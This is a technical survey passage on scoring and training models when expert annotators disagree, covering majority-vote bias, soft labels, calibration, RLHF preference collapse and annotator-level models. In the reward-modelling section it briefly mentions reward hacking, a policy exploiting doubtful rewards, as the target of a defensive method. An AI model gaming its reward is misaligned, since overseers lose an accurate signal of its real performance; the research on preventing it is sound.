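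Scoring a system against majority votes distorts how often it agrees with individual experts. Suppose that for every sentence in a test, 60% of analysts would say "positive". A system that always answers "positive" agrees with 60% of them. If it is scored against the majority vote of three analysts drawn at random for each sentence, its expected score is 65%. With five analysts the expected score is 68%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows.

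The distortion can also reverse a ranking. For example, in a set of ten sentences, 60% of analysts might call six of them positive and the rest call those six negative, while all analysts call the other four negative. A system that always answers "positive" would match a randomly chosen analyst 36% of the time, and one that always answers "negative" would do so 64% of the time. If the gold label is the majority view, the first system would score 60% and the second 40%, so the system that agrees with analysts less often would rank higher.

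Resnick and colleagues choose a scoring method by asking whether an objective answer exists and whether every error is equally harmful, however obvious the item was. A missed tumour harms the patient equally whether or not most radiologists would have caught it, but a hospital may face more liability for missing one that 90% would have caught. If the answer to either question is no, they recommend scoring against individual raters, although for objective questions they recommend this for practical reasons and do not derive it.

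If both answers are yes, the system should be scored against the real outcome, such as a biopsy result. Where no outcome is available, Resnick and colleagues show that no panel size guarantees the right score. Suppose experts' labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect system would score 90% against them, but so would a system that is right only 80% of the time and repeats all the experts' mistakes. Resnick and colleagues think such cases are uncommon, because truth that nobody can observe is usually subjective. That seems too optimistic for medicine, where many patients never have a biopsy.

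### How many experts is a system worth?

An average score of 0.55 against individual experts is hard to interpret, because even the best possible answer may score only 0.60. Resnick and colleagues therefore express a score as "rater equivalence", the smallest number of experts whose combined labels predict another expert's labels as well as the system does.

The method calculates a system's equivalence by repeatedly setting aside one expert's labels and scoring the system against them. Predictions that combine the labels of one, two, three or more of the remaining experts are scored the same way. This gives a curve of human performance by panel size, and the system's equivalence is the panel size at which the curve reaches the system's score. In one illustration of the method, the result is 1.96, which corresponds to a panel with two experts on 96% of items and one on the rest.

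Squared distance makes this easy to work out for the analysts' sentence. If the true shares in the profession are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the shares observed in a panel of k analysts have an expected squared distance of 0.54/k from them. Model C's squared distance is 0.095, so it does about as well as a panel of five or six analysts. Model B does about as well as a panel of two or three.

These figures make the models look too strong, because raw shares are a poor way to combine a few opinions and so weaken the human benchmark. If two analysts both say "positive", their raw shares give it a probability of 100%, although a third might well disagree. Resnick and colleagues instead use the rest of the dataset to estimate how often the next expert says "positive" after two have done so. They prove that this approach gives the human panel its best possible score under any proper scoring rule, if there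 are enough data to estimate those frequencies well.

Small panels limit the method. Setting aside one of HealthBench's two physicians leaves only one for comparison, so an evaluator could learn whether a system matches one physician but not whether it matches three. The estimate also tends to be too high when there are few items, because the curve flattens as the panel grows and a small error in the score can add several experts to the estimate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) addresses a related question about groups of model graders, but it measures how varied their errors are, not how precise their average is.

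### Accepted answers and costs per item

If experts give response sets, an evaluator can credit any answer that enough of them accept. In panel B from the previous section, everyone accepted "yes" and 80% also accepted "no". A majority key marks "no" wrong, while credit in proportion to acceptance gives it 0.8. In the divided panel A, "no" would get 0.4.

An answer should count as correct only if a minimum share of experts accepted it. If one expert's approval were enough, and each expert had a 5% chance of accepting a bad option, that option would enter the answer key 14% of the time with three experts and 64% of the time with twenty. Evaluators should also report the score for random guessing, because it is 0.9 on panel B's item and 0.5 on panel A's.

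A model can also predict the share of experts who accept each option. For this case, Kurniawan and colleagues extend soft accuracy to 2Σ min(pₖ, qₖ) / Σ(pₖ + qₖ). If a model predicts that 90% of panel B accept "yes" and 40% accept "no", it scores 0.84.

Another approach keeps one right answer per item but charges less for mistakes on divided items. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, set the cost of an error on a yes/no item at the size of

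Δ = ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))

Normalised excess cost is the total cost of a model's errors divided by the cost of getting every item wrong. An error on an item with a 10 to 0 vote has a cost of 2.40, about seven times the 0.34 for an item with a 6 to 4 vote.

One classifier of toxic comments had an ordinary error rate of 5.3% and a normalised cost of 1.8%, which means that most of its errors were on comments that also divided people. On images of turkeys that annotators had checked for injuries, the figures were 6.7% and 4.2%. The normalised cost also depends on the formula used, and one based on entropy gave 0.86% on the toxic comments, about half the original figure.

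Using the plain vote margin as the cost gave 1.6%. This version of the measure is closely related to scoring against one expert at a time. If experts split 6 to 4 on an item, choosing the minority answer lowers expected agreement from 0.6 to 0.4, and that loss of 0.2 equals the vote margin. The normalised cost is therefore the system's shortfall from the best possible score, divided by the difference between the best and worst possible scores.

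Vote margins are only a proxy for the real consequences of an error, and a large majority of experts can be wrong. Kang and Mussmann also warn that if few annotators come from marginalised groups, developers could excuse poor performance on comments about those groups by calling the comments ambiguous. Where the real cost of an error is known, such as a legal liability, they suggest using that cost instead of the vote margin.

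A language model's confidence ratings are not a good substitute for the votes. On a sample of the toxic comments, the costs from a language model had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with those from human votes, although the model and the human votes agreed on the label 73% of the time.

### Calibration when experts disagree

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

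Baan and colleagues show that calibration error fails as a measure when the majority label defines what is correct. An oracle that reproduces the exact split of human labels on every item would report 60% confidence in "positive" for the analysts' sentence. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is right 100% of the time and appears badly underconfident. On the part of ChaosNLI that they tested, the oracle's calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa.

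Temperature scaling, the usual fix, can therefore reduce a model's calibration error without improving the model much. It adjusts all of the model's probabilities with a single constant. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the human distribution (half the Manhattan distance) fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaled model made fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

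Baan and colleagues recommend measuring that distance on each item, along with whether the model ranks the labels in the same order as people and whether its entropy matches theirs. As the comparison between B and the honest model showed, the distance isn't a proper scoring rule when the key is a single label, although Baan and colleagues describe it as one. With 100 labels per item, the difference is minor.

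Leznik's *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) keeps the groups used in ordinary calibration error but compares the model's average confidence in each group with the average soft label. In a simulation where a cutoff turned probabilities into yes/no labels, a perfect model's ordinary calibration error stayed at 0.115 whether there were 500 items or 10,000, while its error under the new measure was zero. But averaging within groups can hide large errors. For example, a model that predicts 60% on two items also scores zero if their true shares are 20% and 100%, because those shares average 60%.

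Leznik's broader claim that yes/no outcomes are the wrong test for probabilities goes too far. If a model gives many lesions a 70% chance of being malignant and biopsies confirm 70% of them, the ordinary measure correctly shows no error. The problem comes from replacing a divided panel's answers with the majority answer. Checking confidence against one randomly chosen expert per item would also fix it, since the answers the oracle gives with 60% confidence would then be right 60% of the time.

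### Matching the experts and deciding well

Kang and Mussmann object that soft metrics measure how well a model reproduces the human distribution, not whether it makes good decisions. Model C, for example, is closer to the analysts than B on every distance in the table, but a user who has to publish one tag would get the less popular answer from C.

One reply is that a distribution, unlike a single label, can serve many decisions. Suppose overlooking a statement that an investor reads as negative loses a fund ten times as much as checking a statement unnecessarily. The fund should then check any statement with more than a 1 in 11 (9.1%) chance of a negative reading. The true share of negative readings for this sentence is 10%, so the fund should check it. C's estimate of 25% would lead it to do so, but B's 1% and D's 0% would not. D had the smallest Manhattan distance of the three, and only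 KL penalised it heavily for ruling out the negative reading.

A small distance also limits the harm from relying on the model. If the best and worst outcomes differ by 1, someone who acts on the model's probabilities instead of the true ones loses at most the Manhattan distance on average. For C that limit is 0.50, and its wrong tag lowers agreement with a random analyst by 0.30. The limit is loose for a model as far off as C but becomes useful at distances near 0.05, which small panels cannot measure.

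The two kinds of score often agree. Across Kang and Mussmann's datasets, the rank correlation of normalised cost was about 0.90 with the Brier score and 0.95 or higher with the plain error rate. Their measure therefore changes how serious a model's errors look more than it changes which model is best. On the toxic comments, however, it had almost no correlation (0.02) with F2, a common measure that emphasises finding the rarer class, and annotators disagreed about many of the comments in that class.

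The objection is strongest when an objective answer exists. If one in six dermatologists recognises a melanoma, a model that gives the lesion a one-in-six chance of being melanoma matches the panel perfectly. But a clinic that acted only on probabilities above 50% would send the patient home.

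## Training on the full distribution of expert labels

A model trained only on majority labels gets no direct information about how experts split. Developers can teach it the split by training on the soft label or on each expert's vote as a separate example. In theory, both methods lead to the same predictions, although the training runs differ.

### Three ways to use ten votes

Classifiers usually learn by reducing cross-entropy. If an item's training label is k and the model gives k a probability of qₖ, the loss on that item is −ln qₖ. Suppose a developer trains on the chief executive's sentence, which six analysts labelled positive, three neutral and one negative.

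With majority labels, the sentence appears once, labeled "positive". The loss keeps falling as the model's probability for "positive" approaches 100%, so training pushes the model toward a certainty that the analysts don't share.

With soft labels, the sentence also appears once, but the vote shares weight the loss:

loss = −(0.6 ln q₊ + 0.3 ln q₀ + 0.1 ln q₋)

When each vote is a separate training example, the sentence appears ten times, labelled "positive" in six copies, "neutral" in three and "negative" in one. The average loss over the ten copies equals the soft-label loss. Since cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the fixed entropy of the votes, both methods minimize the loss when the model's probabilities match the vote shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

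Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula still favours a model that matches the experts' label shares exactly. The swapped version is zero for that model and 0.51 for a model that is certain of "positive", so Singh and colleagues are wrong to warn that the swap would favour the certain model. The order matters only when a model can't match the shares.

Small panels add noise to these two methods but don't bias them. Over all possible panels of three analysts, the vote shares average 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model would learn these averages from many similar sentences. If ties go to the middle value, a third of those panels label the sentence "neutral", so a model trained on their majority labels would learn 67% positive, 33% neutral and 0% negative.

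Soft labels and separate votes do differ in individual training steps. The model gives every label a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities, and each training step adjusts the scores. With soft labels, the size of the adjustment depends on qₖ − pₖ, the difference between a label's share of the votes and its predicted probability, so the model stops changing once its prediction matches the shares. With separate votes, a model that already predicts the right shares still moves towards "negative" when trained on the one negative vote, and moves back when trained on the others.

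These movements cancel on average, but they add variance. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the added variance is 1 − Σpₖ², which is 0.54 for this sentence and zero for one that all annotators label the same way. The extra noise therefore comes from items on which annotators disagree.

Using each vote as a separate training example also gives more weight to items with more labels, unless the developer corrects for this. It enlarges the training set too, by a factor of 100 for ChaosNLI.

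### Tests on images, text and legal problems

Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on ChaosNLI, on messages rated for politeness, and on 1,103 photographs chosen to cover a wide range of disagreement. They kept a large pretrained model fixed and trained only a small classifier on top of it, ten times for each kind of label. Soft labels reduced KL divergence from the annotators' label distribution by 32% on the photographs, 16% on politeness and 13% on ChaosNLI. The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but the average of these three is about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and was practically unchanged on the other two datasets.

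Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested whether the way votes are given to a model matters. They trained an image network from scratch on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. In one version, they used a single vote per image on each pass through the data, drawn at random from that image's votes. This has the same expected loss as soft labels and doesn't enlarge the dataset. They also tried label smoothing, which moves the same small share of probability from each image's majority label to the other classes.

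| Training labels | KL divergence from annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.575 | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.473 | 85.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.356 | 86.9% |
| One random vote per pass | 0.352 | 87.0% |

The last two rows are statistically indistinguishable, as the derivation predicts. Label smoothing did worse than either, so discouraging overconfidence doesn't fully explain the benefit of soft labels. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh shuffled the vote shares among the images, accuracy fell to 12%.

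The two methods still produced different networks. Training on random votes led to a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the network's parameters affect the loss less. The maximum curvature there was 105, compared with 242 for soft labels. Flatness may help a network perform well on unfamiliar images, but the evidence here is only suggestive.

Single votes may also work better when labels are scarce. With five simulated annotators per image, cross-entropy against the full set of labels was 0.560 for random votes and 0.586 for soft labels. Methods that used single votes did better in all 12 comparisons, which covered panels of 5 to 50 annotators. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple tests, but five runs per comparison were too few for any difference to reach significance.

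Kurniawan and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 14 training methods on six datasets. Annotators with relevant expertise had labelled four of these, including the lawyers' dataset of 11,000 requests for legal help. Soft labels beat majority labels in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and scoring measure. Separate votes also beat majority labels in 68, though not always the same ones.

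More complicated methods did no better overall. Some weighted annotators by how often they agreed with the majority. Others trained directly on the scoring measure, such as soft accuracy, but even on that measure they beat the two simple methods in only 3 of 26 settings.

The simple methods failed mostly on measures that score only the top answer. On the lawyers' data, with the larger of two language models, both methods did worse than majority labels on the two measures of this kind. This exception matters for anyone building a tool that must name one area of law. Separate votes also did poorly on a set of about 1,000 Arabic posts with three annotators each.

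With the larger model, training on separate votes worked better than training on soft labels for two datasets, one of them ChaosNLI. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from fitting the votes gradually, but they didn't test this. Training longer on soft labels didn't eliminate the difference. Drawing one vote per pass might give the same benefit without a training set 100 times larger, but Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tried it only on photographs.

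### Softer labels or more accurate ones?

Collecting several labels per item also corrects mistakes in the original dataset. If a study compares new soft labels with the old single labels, any improvement may therefore come from these corrections rather than from the soft labels.

Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They had 480 people label images of handwritten digits and of ambiguous digits that a computer made by blending two numerals. For each image, annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. The most popular answer differed from the original label for about 3% of the handwritten digits and 33% of the blended ones.

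The researchers then trained three small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels. On blended digits that the annotators disagreed about, switching to the new majority labels raised accuracy by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and switching from those to soft labels added another 4.4 to 6.3 points. On blended digits that the annotators agreed about, correcting the labels raised accuracy more, by 9 to 15 points.

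Soft labels had a larger effect on predicted probabilities. For the most capable network, KL divergence on contested handwritten digits fell from 2.21 with the original labels to 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. Most of the improvement therefore came from using soft labels rather than new majority labels, even though each image had only six annotators on average. Pavlovic and colleagues caution that these results may not extend to medical images or language. Labeling digits also doesn't involve the differences in professional standards that divide many experts.

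### When single labels score better

A model can get better at predicting probabilities without making better decisions. Suppose 45% of experts would answer "yes" to a question and a model predicts 55%. The KL divergence is only 0.02, but the model's top answer is wrong. If 95% would say "yes" and the model predicts 51%, the top answer is right but the divergence is 0.48. Soft-label training penalizes the second error much more. A model with limited capacity may therefore improve its probabilities without making more correct decisions, and may even make fewer.

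Two 2026 studies seem to conflict on this point. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) trained a language model to find tweets whose argument leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. Soft labels raised recall, the share of such tweets that the model found, from 0.608 to 0.706.

In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (Ohman and Koufakou, 2026), three research assistants marked emotions in sentences from *The Old Man and the Sea*. Training on single labels gave the best F1, a score that combines recall with the share of the model's positive answers that are correct. F1 was 0.616 with single labels, 0.589 with vote shares, and 0.607 with vote shares that also reflected how intense each annotator found the emotion. Both kinds of soft label gave better probabilities than single labels, reducing cross-entropy from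 0.681 to 0.577 with vote shares and 0.548 when intensity was included.

The studies built their single labels in opposite ways. The tweet study used a majority vote, so a contested tweet was labeled "no implicit argument" if most annotators saw none. Soft labels kept some probability on the minority's view, which would help a model find more tweets with implicit arguments. The emotion study counted an emotion as present if any annotator had chosen it, so soft labels lowered the target for contested emotions, often to a half or a third.

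That also put the soft-label models at a disadvantage on F1. They needed a low cutoff to report an emotion that only one annotator had seen. Both ended up at 0.10, the lowest cutoff Ohman and Koufakou tried, and a lower one might have narrowed the gap. The results also come from a single training run, and one of the three annotators labelled only 184 of the 1,677 sentences.

The evidence from the tweets is weak too. The test set had 149 tweets, and the rise in recall amounts to about five more correct detections. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall fell from 0.671 to 0.648, although F1 rose slightly. Pastor and Oostdijk changed the loss function as well as the labels. For soft labels, they used Dawid-Skene probabilities instead of vote shares, and those probabilities estimate a single hidden answer. They call the results preliminary.

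Kang and Mussmann found inconsistent benefits or none when they tried to improve decisions by giving clear-cut items more weight. They tried weighting items by the vote margin, showing clear items more often, dropping the most contested ones, and training a model to predict the margin itself. They cite earlier work which found that such weights have less and less effect as a large network learns to fit all its training data.

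### How preference training turns 60–40 into 58 to 1

Language models also learn from experts who compare two answers and say which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

Suppose 60% of experts prefer answer A to answer B. The usual reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the gap between two rewards into a probability:

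P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If each expert's choice is a separate training example, the loss is again cross-entropy and is lowest when the formula gives 60%, which means a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If developers first reduce the experts' choices to a majority label, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes, the 60/40 split is lost before the language model's training begins. The data show only that A wins, so the loss for this pair keeps falling as the gap grows.

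Even with all the votes, the split may not survive the next stage. There, the developer trains a policy π, the probabilities with which the language model gives each answer, to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the starting policy and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this penalty as the most popular safeguard against chasing the reward until the output becomes nonsense, and says that most implementations use it as of 2026. The best policy under this objective is

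π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

If the starting policy gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the odds of A are e^(0.405/0.1), which equals 1.5¹⁰, or nearly 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

The penalty is too small to preserve the split. Moving from equal odds to 60–40 raises the average reward by 0.041 and the penalty by 0.002. Moving from equal odds to 98–2 raises the reward by 0.196 and the penalty by 0.061, which is a much larger net gain. The best policy would keep the experts' odds of 1.5 to 1 only if β were 1.

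Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general result and note that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, but removing the penalty would reduce diversity further. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that a policy trained without it always gives the answer with the highest reward, which is known as preference collapse.

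A model that always gives the majority answer can satisfy more users than one that reproduces the split among experts. Suppose 60% of experts prefer A and 40% prefer B, and each user is like a randomly chosen expert and sees one answer. A model that always gives A satisfies 60% of users, while one that gives A 60% of the time and B the rest satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But if everyone consults the same model and it always gives A, the view of 40% of experts almost disappears from the answers people see. A single answer that explains both views might serve users better than either policy, if experts on both sides rate it highly.

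### Policies that keep the split

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, divides the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards variety in the answers, and the other, with weight β, keeps them close to what the starting policy would produce. The best policy for two answers becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p(y)^(1/α)

where p(y) is the share of people who prefer y. Setting α to 0.1 along with β gives the usual 58 to 1, while setting α to 1 restores 60–40.

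In tests on language models with seven billion parameters, the method gave more varied answers than DPO. The usual way to get more variety is to sample at a higher temperature, which flattens the probabilities one word at a time, but this reduced quality more than the method did. The method also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. On school mathematics problems with 128 attempts each, it scored 10% above standard DPO on the hard problems, but DPO was better on the easy and medium ones.

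Quality fell as α approached 1, and intermediate values gave the best results. One possible reason follows from the formula. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, an answer that is a million times less likely than another under the starting policy becomes only four times less likely if the reward model scores them equally. The researchers suggest noise in the preferences as another reason. Annotators disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the training sets, and if much of that disagreement was random, favouring the majority removes errors as well as minority views.

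*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims for proportional answers more directly. Its algorithm uses pairwise comparisons to estimate the largest share of the population each group could have, then gives each group's answer a probability proportional to that limit. The paper proves that each group receives at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits. If the limits add up to 1.25, for example, a group with 40% of the population gets at least 32% of the answers. The guarantee is weak when the comparisons leave the group sizes very uncertain.

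### Rewards that show disagreement

A reward gap of 0.41 could mean that nearly all the experts find A and B about equally good, or that two camps each consider the other's answer unacceptable. Because the gap doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones, some researchers replace the single reward with a distribution.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* describes one version that gives each answer a mean reward and a variance. Comparisons alone may not be enough to estimate both. With normally distributed rewards, a 60–40 split is equally consistent with a mean difference of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, or a mean difference of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 10. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it would represent the psychiatrists' ratings of 2 and 4 as a cluster around 3.

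*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) instead allows a reward distribution with several peaks. In a comparison with repeated human ratings, the predicted distribution had multiple peaks more often when people disagreed more. The human ratings often formed clusters or opposite camps, which supports this design. But predicting the camps doesn't determine what the language model should say, and the 58-to-1 problem returns if developers reduce the distribution to its average before training the policy.

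According to *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), preference-learning methods that estimate uncertainty typically ignore it when they train the policy. The paper's method instead reduces the reward where annotators' scores vary. In the two-answer example, cutting the reward gap to a tenth of its size would bring the odds back to 1.5 to 1. However, the method uses hand-crafted annotations instead of a learned reward model, and it is meant to stop a system from exploiting doubtful rewards. A smaller reward makes the policy more cautious but doesn't guarantee each camp its share of the policy's answers.

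Preserving the split is also a mistake if the votes don't reflect real preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotators have no stable preference and answer only because the task requires it. As with panel B's forced choices, a 60% vote for A can come from 20% who prefer it and 80% who pick at random. Always giving A would then suit everyone, while a 60–40 policy would reproduce the random picks. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that pooling valid disagreements into one reward determines which interpretations a model can still learn. Developers can find out which problem they have by offering experts a "tie" option and repeating some comparisons.

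## Predicting how an individual expert would judge

A soft label gives the share of experts who hold each view, but not which experts hold it. Suppose two panels of ten analysts label the same ten sentences, and both split six to four in the same way on every sentence. On the first panel, the same four analysts always dissent, perhaps because they cover bonds while the others cover stocks. On the second, each analyst dissents on four sentences, with no pattern. Both panels produce the same soft labels, but if a bank hires one analyst at random from the first panel, there is a 40% chance that the analyst will give the minority label on all ten sentences. Any analyst from the second panel would give it on four.

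An annotator model predicts how a particular annotator would label an item. On the first panel, such a model could get every label right once it had learned each analyst's habits. On the second, knowing which analyst is labelling doesn't help, and no model's expected accuracy can exceed 60%. Modelling individuals therefore improves predictions only to the extent that their disagreements are stable.

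### Three designs

The most direct design gives the model a separate output for each annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) tests a version in which a shared network turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each annotator turns those numbers into a prediction. Each layer learns only from its annotator's labels. The spread of the predictions also serves as a measure of uncertainty, and it tracked real disagreement better than traditional methods did. However, with 768 numbers per text and three possible labels, each annotator's layer has about 2,300 weights, which is a lot to learn from someone who labelled 20 items.

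A second design stores a short vector for each annotator:

P(label | item i, annotator j) = softmax(φ(hᵢ, eⱼ))

Here hᵢ represents the item, eⱼ is the annotator's vector, φ is a function learned from everyone's labels, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. Annotators who label similarly get similar vectors, so one person's labels can improve the model's predictions for another. Xu and Jurgens note that this design can handle thousands of annotators with few labels each.

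The third design puts some of an annotator's past labels into a language model's prompt, followed by the new item, and needs no weights for each person. In tests on hate speech and offensive language, *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead asked models to consider several points of view, without giving them any individual's history. When it added examples to the prompts, the models often failed to reproduce the full range of human judgments.

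### Jury learning

Once a model can predict each annotator's vote, somebody has to decide whose votes count. A majority vote implicitly favours whichever group is largest in the dataset. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user decide by filling twelve seats on a jury, either by naming individual annotators or by specifying the characteristics jurors should have.

Suppose a model predicts that 80% of share analysts and 30% of bond analysts would call a sentence good news. A jury with six of each would be 55% positive on average. With three share analysts and nine bond analysts, the average would drop to 42.5%, which changes the majority verdict.

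The system draws 100 juries that fit the user's specification, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median of those averages. It also shows how many of the juries would have decided differently, and can search for the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

Gordon and colleagues trained a jury learning model on 107,620 social media comments, which 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The model borrows from film recommendation systems and combines a representation of the comment with vectors for the annotator and the annotator's groups. On new comments, its predictions missed individual ratings by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everybody, missed by 0.90, and a version given only the annotators' groups missed by 0.81, so most of the improvement came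 from information about individuals. The standard classifier's average error was also much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), a gap that nearly disappeared with jury learning (0.65 and 0.62).

The model may have achieved this gain largely by learning which annotators are strict. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which simply shifting a classifier's threshold for each annotator made it far more accurate. Learning strictness would help little on HealthBench, where physicians hardly differed in how strict they were overall.

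The researchers then asked online moderators to compose juries for an imaginary platform. The proportion of non-White members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. These juries changed 13.6% of the classifier's decisions on average, mostly on divisive comments. This shows that a jury's composition matters, but there was no independent standard to check whether the new decisions were better. A user could also choose a jury to get the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish their jury's composition and remain accountable for its decisions, which seems like the least they should do.

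### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The LeWiDi competitions provide the broadest comparison of annotator models. The first, in 2021, covered text and images, and the second, in 2023, focused on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. The third kept the older task of predicting the soft label and added the task of predicting each annotator's label. Leonardelli and colleagues count 15 teams, although the leaderboard lists 13 plus two baselines.

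There were four datasets. The irony dataset had 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages, with yes/no labels from 506 crowd workers. In the sarcasm dataset, 872 people rated about 7,000 replies from 1 to 6. The other two datasets each had 500 items and four annotators. In one, the annotators rated whether two questions were paraphrases on a scale from −5 to 5. The other was VariErr NLI, the inference dataset with written explanations.

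Opt-ICL (Sorensen and Choi, 2025, *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*) won overall on both tasks. It uses a 12-billion-parameter language model trained first on more than 40 other datasets involving human variation or uncertainty, then on the competition data. Its prompt contains as many of the annotator's past labels as fit, about 16 for irony and 29 to 35 for the other competition datasets. DeMeVa (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*) came second. It put ten past labels per annotator into the prompts of commercial and open models without training them. The team twinhter came third with a much smaller network trained on pairs of texts and annotators.

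Lower scores are better in the table. The soft-label scores are Manhattan distances for irony and inference and Wasserstein distances for the two rating scales. The individual scores are error rates for irony and inference and, for the rating scales, the average error as a share of the scale's range. The baseline always predicts the most frequent answer.

| Dataset and task | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Baseline |
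|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, soft label | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Sarcasm, soft label | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Paraphrase, soft label | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference, soft label | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| Irony, individual | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm, individual | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase, individual | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
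| Inference, individual | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

Individual irony labels were very hard to predict. Opt-ICL was the only system that did significantly better than the baseline, and it still got 28.9% of labels wrong, compared with the baseline's 31.6%. The systems did much better on the datasets with four annotators, where twinhter did best, but those test sets had only 50 items each.

All three leading systems built their soft labels from predictions for individuals. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions overall. But the evidence is mixed. One team trained directly on the irony soft labels, without annotator information, and scored 0.428, a statistical tie with Opt-ICL. Another team tied for first on the inference soft labels by measuring how far machine-written explanations conflicted. Both teams ranked low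 overall because they entered only one dataset each and received baseline scores for the others.

### What the systems learned from

Opt-ICL relied heavily on annotators' past labels. When Sorensen and Choi cut the examples to one per annotator, performance fell on all four datasets and both tasks, significantly in seven of the eight comparisons. Average error on the paraphrase dataset rose from 0.119 to 0.216, even though the prompt still identified the annotator and the model had trained on that person's labels. Removing age, gender and other demographic details made no significant difference on three datasets and only a slight one on the irony dataset (0.289 to 0.295). One lower-ranked team, though, found that nationality and ethnicity helped its smaller network.

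Ignatev and colleagues found that their models copied one annotator's scoring habit. This paraphrase annotator gave a 0 to most unrelated questions, where the others used negative numbers. The models never predicted a 0 for the two annotators who rarely gave that score. Adding the annotators' written explanations to the prompts improved the predictions, mainly on soft labels. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* reports that models can learn to reproduce an annotator's explanations along with the labels.

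The models did worse on items that look simple but divide people. Ignatev and colleagues report that models often predicted unanimous agreement on such items. In one exchange, someone reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?", which more than half the annotators found ironic.

### Reading the winning score

Opt-ICL's distance of 0.422 on irony, against 0.518 for the baseline, is a better result than it looks. The test items had only about five labels each, so even a perfect prediction of the true shares would have an average distance of 0.33 on an item that splits people 60 to 40, and 0.26 on one that splits them 80 to 20. The true shares are unknown, but if the average floor lay between those two values, Opt-ICL closed roughly 35 to 50% of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. If most people would agree on most items, the floor is lower and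 Opt-ICL closed less of the gap.

Opt-ICL averaged its predictions for the particular people who had labelled each item, rather than predicting the population's split. A system that does this can in principle beat the floor. If half of all annotators always answer "ironic" and the other half never do, five random labels will be 0.375 away from an even split on average, but a system that has learned each person's habit can predict those labels exactly. This gives annotator models an advantage on the soft-label task that is unrelated to estimating wider opinion. The advantage was probably small on irony, because Opt-ICL improved only a little on the baseline for individuals.

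Every annotator in the test data had also labelled training items, as Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge, so the competition did not test predictions for new people. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) did test them, using five datasets with 2,614 annotators in total. Giving a language model each annotator's identification number greatly improved its predictions for annotators whose labels it had trained on. For new people, both the number and demographic details gave a negligible gain at most over the text alone. A new person's number could not have helped, because the model had never seen it, but demographic details could have. A system like Opt-ICL might adapt to a new annotator from a few example labels, but the competition did not test this.

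### Nine experts and their business proposals

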